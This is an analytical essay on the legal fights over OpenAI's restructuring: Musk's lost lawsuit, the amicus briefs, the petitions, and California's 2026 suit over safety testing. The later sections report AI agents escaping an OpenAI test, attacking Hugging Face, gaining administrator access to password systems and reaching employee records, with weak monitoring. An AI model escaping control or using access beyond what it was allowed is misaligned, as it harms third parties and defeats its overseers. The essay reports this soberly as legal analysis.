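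He also argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which the Daily Journal described as removing the profit caps. But Microsoft's return on that investment still had a cap, and the deal was the same kind as the earlier ones, though much larger.

The open-source term was even harder to reconcile with his timeline. In September 2020, almost eleven months before the cut-off, OpenAI licensed its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft, and Musk responded publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can say which event persuaded it.

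Still, the time limit for suing puts donors in an awkward position when a charity changes in small steps. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that nothing had been lost, because the nonprofit controlled the new company and would receive everything above the caps. That answer was weaker by the time the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but Musk's deadline to sue had passed.

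An attorney general has longer to sue, because section 12596 of the California Government Code allows ten years from when a claim arises to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property. If a claim over the 2019 transfer of assets arose when OpenAI announced the company, California could bring it until March 2029. A claim over the 2020 amendment that removed the open-source promise would expire in April 2030. California's 2025 agreement not to object concerned the recapitalization and reserved the state's other rights, so it did not clearly rule out either claim.

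The longer period suits an enforcer that has few staff and often learns of a problem from a charity's filings years later. It also means a charity's investors face the risk of a state lawsuit long after its donors can no longer sue.

### What Musk asked for

Until three weeks before the trial, Musk wanted the money for himself. In January 2026 he told the court that he sought disgorgement, meaning that OpenAI should hand over what it had wrongly gained. His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, calculated the nonprofit's gain roughly as follows:

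gain = value of the company × nonprofit's share × portion due to Musk's contributions

As a hypothetical example, if the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's share were 40%, and Musk had contributed half of the value of that share, the gain would be $100 billion. Wazzan attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts, about 3,500 times what he gave.

According to OpenAI (2026), this plan would have required the nonprofit to pay Musk more than $100 billion. That was a strange remedy for breach of a charitable trust, because most of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion holding would have gone to a donor who said he was defending the charity.

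On 7 April 2026 Musk changed course. He now asked the court to:

- return all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Altman and Brockman as officers
- order OpenAI to honour its original commitments, under the court's continuing supervision
- undo the October 2025 recapitalization

These remedies suited a charity case much better, but they created new legal problems for Musk. OpenAI objected that he was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled he could not do. Under section 5223 of the California Corporations Code, only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. OpenAI also said it had had no chance to gather evidence on these remedies, because Musk's lawyers had told the judge in March that he sought the same single remedy on all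 four claims.

OpenAI also argued that the attorneys general had already dealt with the restructuring. They had spent more than a year on it, negotiated changes and still supervised the nonprofit, so a federal judge who reopened the deal would displace them. Musk had asked for an injunction in 2024 partly because OpenAI might never obtain their approval. OpenAI had since obtained it, and Musk had not tried to stop the deal before it closed. His own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that his "concern is not this transaction itself" but the earlier restructurings.

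This was a strong argument against undoing the recapitalization, because more than five months had passed and many investors had relied on the deal. It also has some support in Delaware law. Justice Walsh wrote in the Kirby case that an attorney general who leaves a deal alone effectively approves it for the charity's beneficiaries.

This argument was weaker against the rest of Musk's case. The attorneys general had agreed not to oppose a particular transaction, but they had not decided whether Musk's gifts carried conditions in 2016 or whether OpenAI broke them in 2019. If a donor has his own right to enforce a gift, a state official's decision not to sue should not remove it. The donor in *L.B. Research* did not need the attorney general's agreement.

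Gonzalez Rogers had decided to hear evidence on remedies without the jury. She began on 18 May, while the jurors were deliberating, and Wazzan testified first. He had spoken for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had reached a verdict.

### The appeal and the open questions

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He also wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. But Musk had lost on timing, and the verdict set no precedent about what a charity may do with its assets.

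Musk would have a difficult appeal, as Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). When he learned enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. In the Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* (2026), law professor Shubha Ghosh said that rulings on limitation periods can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, because the rule is usually clear. Musk would do better to argue that the jury received the wrong legal test for when the limitation period starts. Even if he won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial, where OpenAI could again dispute his standing and the existence of a trust.

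Savitt called the verdict "substantive" because, in his view, it meant Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. But the jury had to decide only when Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue, not why he waited. It did not decide whether OpenAI had accepted his money on two conditions, whether OpenAI had broken them, or whether Altman and Brockman had gained unfairly. No court ruled on whether the 2019 transfer was fair to the nonprofit or whether the 2025 recapitalization complied with charity law. The trial also did not cover a second set of claims, mostly about competition, or OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk.

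The rulings on standing are also uncertain to last, because no appeals court has yet considered Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning on the Third Restatement or donor-advised funds. Another donor to an AI charity could cite that reasoning, but would be wise to get the conditions of the gift in writing and to sue within three years of the first sign that the charity was breaking them.

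## Petitioners, former employees and friends of the court

Unlike Musk, most people who objected to OpenAI's restructuring had given it no money. They also held no seat on its board and had no right to sue. Instead, they wrote to the attorneys general, sent arguments to the judge in Musk's case, and asked the legislature for a new law. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that many of them had criticized most.

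### Two briefs in December

A friend-of-the-court brief, or amicus brief, is a written argument from someone who is not a party to a case. It can give the judge facts or legal arguments that the parties have missed. The filer cannot add claims to the case or appeal the decision, and the judge does not have to respond to the brief or even accept it.

Encode, a youth group with more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief on 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI published its conversion plan. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only Musk's request to stop the conversion and did not address his competition claims. Musk consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

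Encode wrote about the public interest, which a judge must weigh when considering an injunction. The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to advance its mission, but under Delaware law a PBC's directors owe the public no such duty. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it. It also quoted a 2022 message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", a power the nonprofit would lose under the new plan.

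Encode also argued that control over the development of AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Encode reasoned that, if this was true, no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. A judge might doubt OpenAI's claim about money and still accept that a charity created to guide a technology cannot do so with cash alone.

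Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, filed a brief on 30 December. Unlike Encode, she could have sued OpenAI herself. In the brief, she disclosed that her office was investigating the restructuring, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk's side welcomed the investigation but told the judge that Delaware had acted too late and could not protect the plaintiffs' interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). The second point was fair, because an attorney general enforces a charity's purpose and has no duty to defend one donor's terms.

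Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted both briefs but mentioned neither in her ruling of 4 March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She relied on OpenAI's certificate when discussing the public interest, and on Musk's lawyers for her account of the harm, which was that donors' tax deductions would help pay for a conversion. The motion failed on the question of whether Musk's gifts created a trust, which Encode had not discussed.

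### Twelve former employees

On 11 April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief supporting Musk. Most had worked on AI safety or policy, according to Fortune (2025). The former employees, who could describe what OpenAI had told recruits, wrote that nonprofit control had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". According to NBC San Diego, Lessig wrote that a conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on OpenAI's commitments.

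One of the twelve, Todor Markov, told Fortune that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. That makes him a more credible critic than Musk, who owned a competitor.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief when she ruled on OpenAI's motions to dismiss. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues. Judges usually assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so more supporting facts rarely change the result. The employees' account would have been more relevant to the request for an injunction, which she had already denied, or to the trial, as testimony.

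Two weeks after that ruling, OpenAI quoted the rejected brief to California's attorney general to defend having created the 2019 structure. The company cited the former employees' description of that structure as a "fundamental safeguard".

### A petition and an open letter

The San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants to local charities, and the nonprofit LatinoProsperity led a coalition that went to Attorney General Rob Bonta instead of the judge. On 29 January 2025 the coalition first asked him to act, according to the foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025), and on 9 April it filed a formal petition. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) counted about 60 petitioners and reported that the petition would oblige Bonta to respond, but he could do so without suing anyone.

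The petitioners wanted a repeat of the Blue Cross settlement. They asked Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets and move those assets to independent charities. Besides complaining about the 2019 transfer and Altman's return in 2023, they accused OpenAI of breaking a promise on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on long-term risks, but it disbanded the team within a year. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* treats this as evidence that the nonprofit's board could no longer protect its mission.

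The coalition overstated the sum at stake. Its press release, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, published by the San Francisco Foundation, referred to "up to $300 billion in charitable assets", but that was the value of the whole company, including the large part that belonged to investors and employees. The coalition did not demand that OpenAI keep its existing structure. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, Fred Blackwell, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025).

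Later that month, Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring, however much the nonprofit would be paid for giving up control. Its signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, ten former OpenAI employees, and Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who had signed Encode's brief. The letter compared OpenAI's plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

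They also argued that, as OpenAI described the deal, the nonprofit would give up control without being paid for it, an objection that even a supporter of the sale could accept. OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would receive shares in the new company in exchange for its economic interest in the old one. Consumers Union's method for valuing health insurers would have added a premium for control.

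The signers expected OpenAI to argue that it needed investors' money to build AGI before a Chinese company did. In their view, a charity worried about this could give its researchers and computers to another American company or to the government, much as OpenAI had promised in its Charter to help a safer rival. Their argument follows from OpenAI's stated mission, but the transfer would have been risky, because the nonprofit would have depended on the recipient to be careful.

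The letter urged the attorneys general to make OpenAI answer 13 questions, such as what had changed since Altman praised its safeguards to Congress in 2023. It also asked them to preserve six protections. The October 2025 agreements kept the Charter and part of the nonprofit's control, but not the profit caps or the nonprofit's ownership of AGI.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition on 15 May 2025, ten days after OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

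| Petitioners' complaint | OpenAI's answer | How well the answer holds |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit will lose all control | It will appoint and remove the PBC's directors | True of the May plan, but the petitioners were criticising the December one |
| OpenAI diverted charitable assets | The nonprofit's main assets are its stakes in the company, which it received for fair value and still holds | Depends on whether the independent valuation that the nonprofit's board commissioned was sound |
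| Employees gained from charitable assets | OpenAI needs to offer employees a financial interest to attract talent | Reasonable, if what each person received matched the value of their work |
| OpenAI illegally dropped its open-source promise | None | The complaint stands |
| OpenAI broke federal tax rules | A charity may work through a business, and the tax authorities decide such questions | The attorney general's office had also left these questions to the IRS |
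| The state should value the assets and move them to independent charities | No change of control is planned, and the petitioners relied on Musk's "sham bid" | Weak on valuation, because the nonprofit was still going to exchange its stake for shares |

The lawyers also said OpenAI had done nothing like the conduct in the court cases the petitioners cited. In two of those cases, charities had allegedly handed property to their own members, and in a third, telephone fundraisers had deceived donors. OpenAI declined to argue about whether California or Delaware law applied, since it was cooperating with both states.

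*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, questioned the new structure because no Delaware PBC had ever been held liable for failing to serve its public mission. The nonprofit's power to replace the PBC's directors therefore mattered more than the directors' legal duty to consider the mission.

OpenAI tried both to rebut California's charities and to win them over. It had appointed a commission to advise on its charitable work, and the commission contacted every petitioner for ideas. One member, Robert Ross, had run the California Endowment, a foundation created through the Blue Cross conversion that the petitioners wanted Bonta to copy.

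### Suing in the state's name

A person without standing can ask California's attorney general for relator status, which is permission to sue in the state's name. If the reader at Marsh's library were granted it, she could sue the directors over the nightclub lease, normally at her own expense and under the attorney general's control. Attorneys general rarely grant it, because doing so lends the state's authority to someone whose motives they may not share.

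Musk and Shivon Zilis applied to Attorney General Bonta for relator status so they could bring a self-dealing claim against OpenAI's leaders under section 5233 of the California Corporations Code. Only the attorney general, the charity itself or one of its members, a current director or officer, or a relator can bring that claim. Bonta had not answered by March 2025, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because Musk and Zilis fitted none of these categories.

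Bonta's office refused the application on 14 April. OpenAI told the judge of the refusal the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office said that Musk had not shown how his suit would benefit the public, and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier he had led the $97.4 billion bid for them. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

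The refusal was reasonable, and seemed more so in January 2026, when Musk asked the court to award OpenAI's gains to him. But it may have hurt Musk beyond the loss of his self-dealing claim, because a relator suing in the state's name could have argued for the attorney general's ten-year deadline instead of the three-year one under which he lost at trial.

### Joining the case

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, a group that opposed the restructuring, went further than those who filed briefs and tried to join Musk's lawsuit as a party. Federal judges can let an outsider intervene if the case may affect an interest that the existing parties will not protect. An intervener can present evidence and appeal, which an amicus cannot. But a group that wants its own remedy also needs its own standing, so intervention does not help people whose only interest is that of the general public. The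 jury in 2026 considered only Musk's claims.

### Subpoenas to the critics

Musk's lawsuit also allowed OpenAI to demand documents from people outside the case. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home at dinner time. He said OpenAI was seeking his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, and accused the company of using the Musk case to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists.

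Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. He said Encode had supported Musk in court, so OpenAI could fairly ask who was funding the group and whether Musk was involved. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI had fair reason to ask whether Musk was funding Encode. Encode had declared in its brief that only it and its lawyers paid for the filing, but that did not cover its general funding. A narrow request for records of payments from Musk would have settled the matter. Encode's messages to legislators about new AI laws, which OpenAI also requested, had little to do with whether OpenAI broke a promise to a donor. A charity with a handful of staff may decide that another brief is not worth the trouble of arguing over such requests, which a large company can easily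 pay lawyers to do.

### Bills and ballot measures

A legislature can give an attorney general new powers or forbid a transaction. In 1993, Phillip Isenberg's bill led Blue Cross of California to promise $100 million to charity before the bill had passed. California's Assembly Bill 501 of 2025, by Assemblymember Diane Papan, would have stopped an AI nonprofit like OpenAI from converting, but that April Papan replaced its text with provisions on aircraft liens.

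In late 2025, opponents of the restructuring also filed a proposed California ballot measure that would let the state revisit it, but OpenAI had already issued its new shares by then. Unlike a law that forbids a deal in advance, one passed afterward has to account for investors who relied on the rules at the time.

### Did the pressure change the plan?

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The petition, the former employees' brief and the open letter had all appeared in the previous four weeks. OpenAI credited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. According to a news report in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, the change came "amid escalating scrutiny".

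The timing suggests that the outsiders had some influence, but OpenAI faced other pressures in the same weeks. Jennings had been reviewing the plan since October 2024, before any of the outsiders' briefs or petitions, and she credited the change to herself and Bonta. Musk's claim about his gifts was heading for trial, and his bid had given OpenAI's managers a reason to want a controlling shareholder that nobody could buy. The outsiders could not have stopped the deal themselves, but either attorney general could have asked a court to stop it.

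The new plan's content is better evidence of what moved OpenAI than its date. OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control, as Encode and the open letter's signers had urged, but rejected the coalition's main demand, that an independent charity hold the assets. After the announcement Blackwell repeated that OpenAI should transfer its assets to a trust "completely separate from any for-profit interests". If public pressure alone had moved OpenAI, the coalition, with its dozens of local organisations, might have expected to get more. The attorneys general may have found the argument about control more persuasive as charity law, because it followed from the nonprofit's stated purpose.

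Outsiders probably helped most by doing work that the states' lawyers could use. They collected OpenAI's old promises, pointed out that the nonprofit would receive nothing for giving up control, and made it harder for an elected official to quietly allow the plan. This may have strengthened the attorneys general in private talks, but nobody can say how much without knowing what was said.

### Whether more people should be able to sue

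All of these efforts depended on persuading someone else to act. To change this, the signers of the open letter asked that the power to enforce OpenAI's duty to its mission extend beyond the attorneys general to directors and "parties with a special interest in the matter."

The case for wider standing is that people who notice a breach often cannot sue over it. The former employees knew what OpenAI had promised its staff, and some had much to lose by speaking. If Bonta and Jennings had ignored the December plan, none of the signers could have asked a judge to examine it. A law could allow suits by former employees, or by a minimum number of nonprofits acting together, without opening the courts to everyone.

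Opponents worry about harassing lawsuits, because a charity sued by every dissatisfied group would spend money on lawyers that it should spend on its purpose. OpenAI could cite Musk's lawsuit as an example. He brought 26 claims, many of which the judge dismissed, and after 21 months the jury found that he had brought his main claim too late. He also ran a competing company, which could gain from a long case even if he lost.

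A broad mission makes this worse. Marsh's library has a few thousand readers, who mostly want it to stay open. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Of the two main groups that claimed to speak for them, one would have accepted a conversion at the right price and the other rejected it at any price. If both could sue, a judge would have to choose between them, or OpenAI might settle with whichever asked for less.

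Relator status is already a compromise, because it lets an official keep out a competitor like Musk. But an attorney general who neglects a charity also decides whether anyone else may sue on its behalf. California could require the attorney general to give written reasons for each refusal and let a judge review them. It could also bar relators from receiving any money except their legal costs, with everything else going to the charity. That would have ruled out the $134 billion that Musk once sought, though a competitor might still fund a suit just for the delay.

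## California and Delaware act against OpenAI, 2026

In 2025 OpenAI's critics tried to persuade the attorneys general of California and Delaware to sue the company over its restructuring. Both offices acted against OpenAI in late 2026, but over its safety testing. In July of that year, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Delaware later subpoenaed OpenAI, and California sued it on 16 November, just over a year after OpenAI had made its commitments to the two states.

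### A second separate director

The California memorandum required that, by 27 October 2026, one director besides Zico Kolter serve on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI met the deadline on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

Critics of the restructuring reviewed the year on the website *OpenAI Report Card* and concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". They complained that it had acted at the last minute and that Christiano's appointment looked like a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The first complaint is unfair, since Christiano joined almost seven weeks early. The second may be right about OpenAI's motives, but a director appointed for publicity has the same vote and duties as any other.

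When the deal closed, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. In July, OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. A year after the deal closed, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both. The memorandum allowed this because it required a fixed number of separate directors instead of a proportion. If California had asked for a quarter of the Foundation's directors to be separate, OpenAI would have needed three.

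Christiano and Kolter may be able to sue the nine colleagues who can outvote them. In Musk's case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that California's rule letting a charity's directors sue applies to OpenAI's nonprofit. If other judges agree, either man could bring the kind of case that the 2025 petitioners could only ask an attorney general to bring.

The critics also cite evidence from Musk's lawsuit about directors' outside investments. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's dealings.

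The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further than the evidence in calling this self-dealing. The Kirby case showed that a deal in which directors have an interest can be lawful if it is fair. The contract also belongs to the company, so the state would have to show that it harmed the Foundation. D'Angelo's position is still awkward because, when the restructuring closed, he sat on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the company's releases, and a company that releases fewer models may need fewer chips.

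### Reports, meetings and a share listing

The memorandum's other regular duties are harder for outsiders to check. The company had to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first report was presumably due by the end of October 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI published one.

The memorandum also requires regular meetings with the attorney general's staff. In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. His statement shows contact between the two sides, but not whether the scheduled meetings took place. A meeting could not have given the state much warning of the attack, because OpenAI says it learned of it from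 Hugging Face days later.

The largest change facing the Foundation is OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had filed confidentially with the SEC for a stock market listing. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) gave the company's valuation as $852 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* cited reports of up to $1 trillion.

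OpenAI may not have to notify California before it goes public, because the memorandum's 21-day notice requirement does not cover an ordinary sale of shares. OpenAI would usually need the Foundation's approval, but not the state's, to create a new class of voting shares for the listing.

A listing would weaken the Foundation's position slightly. If its stake is still 26% and OpenAI sells new shares that make up a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall to 23.4%. It would still appoint the directors through its special Class N shares. But other shareholders can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote, and the proportion of them who would have to agree would fall from about 90% to 87%. Each later share sale would lower that proportion a little more.

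The coalition EyesOnOpenAI (2026) wrote to Bonta in May, during the Musk trial, asking him to value the nonprofit's assets and check that OpenAI was keeping to the memorandum before the listing went ahead. It was right to want this done first, because a judge who is reluctant to disturb the shares of a few hundred professional investors would be much more reluctant once pension funds and members of the public had bought shares.

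### A test that came before any release

The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its authority over internal testing is less certain, and OpenAI was still testing the models internally when they attacked Hugging Face. When the attorneys general negotiated the deal, they may have assumed that a model could not harm the public until OpenAI released it.

The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher about safety than about the board, but some of its charges are weak. It accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, yet OpenAI had disbanded the first team listed by mid-2024, more than a year before the memorandum. A more relevant charge is that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed models for dangerous abilities, right before the Hugging Face attack.

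The memorandum does not require the Foundation to give the committee enough staff, though the critics also believe that it does. If the committee had too little help to oversee OpenAI's testing, as the critics suspect, that is a flaw in what the states negotiated and probably not a breach.

OpenAI has been fairly open about part of the failure, admitting that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It also began voluntarily publishing reports of other incidents, and wrote to California's governor to support a stronger state safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

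### Two subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the Delaware Department of Justice had since served its own investigative subpoena.

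Delaware's subpoena could matter for the restructuring, although a subpoena is not an accusation. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had agreed not to oppose the restructuring only on the condition that OpenAI kept its commitments. When she announced that decision, the Delaware Department of Justice said it had secured "action on safety". Records of how OpenAI supervised its tests would help her judge whether the company had taken that action. But Jennings also enforces Delaware's consumer law, and may be investigating OpenAI as she would any other company.

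### California's complaint

Two weeks later, Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models could break into computer networks and sometimes behaved destructively, yet removed their safeguards and tested them in an environment with known flaws. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

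Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving people. The company had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. According to the complaint, it broke its internal policies and kept testing even when evidence showed that its safeguards were inadequate.

California describes the Hugging Face attack as one of many incidents. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), agents in one incident gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.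 The count of 80 does not show how serious most of the incidents were, because an agent that read a website without permission might count the same as one that attacked a company.

Bonta says he lacks that detail because OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages that described some incidents in general terms, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR reports that he also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

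OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to. Each side can find some support in the number 80, since OpenAI revealed it to the state but apparently said little about the incidents behind it. The lawsuit came 47 days after the September subpoena, and large companies often take longer than that to produce documents. The court will probably have to decide whether OpenAI delayed or refused, and a delay would be easier to excuse.

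Pusateri also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. There is some truth in that, because Anthropic and Meta have both reported break-ins by their own AI systems. The comparison is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI's testing was unusually careless, but it does not answer the charge of deception, which depends on whether OpenAI told the public that it watched its tests constantly when it did not.

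Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop endangering the public, hand over wrongful gains and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. NPR and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that he was also seeking damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement (an order to end a nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". Damages would compensate victims such as Hugging Face, which can file their own lawsuits.

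### Business law instead of charity law

The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. It cites no charity statute. The opening paragraphs describe OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" that must develop its models safely "like any business". They do not mention the memorandum, or that one of the defendants is a charity with a legal duty to benefit humanity.

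Suppose Helen Marsh's library told the town that it had hired a fire crew for a fireworks display, but it hadn't, and three houses burned. The attorney general could sue over the false promise and the danger without asking whether fireworks served the library's purpose. Under charity law, he would have to examine how the directors acted. If they had asked about the crew and a manager had lied to them, the directors might have done nothing wrong.

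The table compares the two laws in California's complaint with the charity claim the state could have brought. The last column lists defences that OpenAI may not have raised.

| Legal route | What the state must prove | What it could win | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | An injunction, disgorgement, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | Its statements about safety were true, or too general to mislead anyone |
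| Public nuisance | OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable harm or danger to many people | An order to end the danger, possibly at OpenAI's expense | The attacks harmed particular organisations, not the community at large |
| Charity law and the memorandum | The Foundation's directors breached their duties or abandoned its purpose, or OpenAI broke a promise to the state | Removal of directors, repayment of the charity's losses, or an order enforcing the safety committee's powers | The directors made an honest judgment about how to pursue the mission |

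Bonta can support the deception claim by comparing OpenAI's public statements with its later admissions. He does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money. The nuisance claim is less certain, because the known victims are separate organisations and the most serious harms have not happened. Bonta argues that similar agents could interfere with power grids, hospital systems and banks. OpenAI had to warn dozens of other organisations, which makes this more plausible and helps him show that the danger is likely to recur without a court order.

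A charity claim would require evidence about individual directors. Delaware law, which the memorandum applies to the Foundation's board, rarely holds directors responsible for poor supervision unless they made no real effort to supervise or knowingly ignored warnings. Bonta wrote in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). That is close to the test for directors, but he was accusing the organisation as a whole, and to win a charity case he would have to show which directors saw the warnings.

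A claim based on the memorandum might be somewhat easier. OpenAI promised that the company's directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. If he could prove that the directors themselves chose to keep testing for commercial reasons, he would also show that OpenAI broke this promise. If engineers or executives made the choice and never told the board, OpenAI could answer that the promise did not apply because the directors had made no decision.

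In most charity cases, the state tries to recover money for the charity. Here the Foundation is a defendant, so any penalty it had to pay would come out of its charitable funds. That would be odd, because the official seeking the penalty is also responsible for protecting those funds, although the company could presumably pay instead.

How large the penalties could be depends on how the court counts violations, which is not yet known. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted each user who saw a misleading statement, a million users would make the maximum $2.5 billion. California's charity statute has a higher maximum per violation, but only for intentional deception or fraud.

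### Why Bonta may have left charity law aside

The reasons for this choice can only be inferred, but the most likely one is the available evidence. OpenAI's blog posts, its disclosures and the number it gave the state are enough to begin a deception case. A case against the directors needs board minutes and internal messages, and Bonta's complaint is partly about how few internal records OpenAI has handed over.

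He may also have wanted a ruling that would apply to other companies. In September he said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, Shopifreaks reported. He did not list charity law, which would be of little use against Meta or Google because no charity controls them. But a judgment that careless testing is an unfair business practice or a nuisance would affect every AI developer in California.

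A less flattering explanation is that a claim under the memorandum would have drawn attention to Bonta's own deal. He would have had to explain why the safety committee and regular meetings he negotiated had not prevented more than 80 losses of control. On the other hand, LAist reported that he had promised in 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI's adherence to its charitable mission, and enforcing the memorandum would have been an obvious way to show he meant it.

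An injunction could require OpenAI to monitor its tests better, but a judge hearing a consumer and nuisance case is unlikely to change who sits on the Foundation's board or clarify what its safety committee may stop. A charity case could have done both. OpenAI would also have found it harder to complain of being singled out in a charity case, since it made promises to the state that its competitors did not.

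Bonta can still bring such a case. He reserved his rights in the memorandum, and California allows ten years to enforce a charitable trust. His lawyers will now be able to demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision. If those records show that directors knew agents were escaping and approved more tests anyway, he would have the evidence he probably lacks today for a charity claim.

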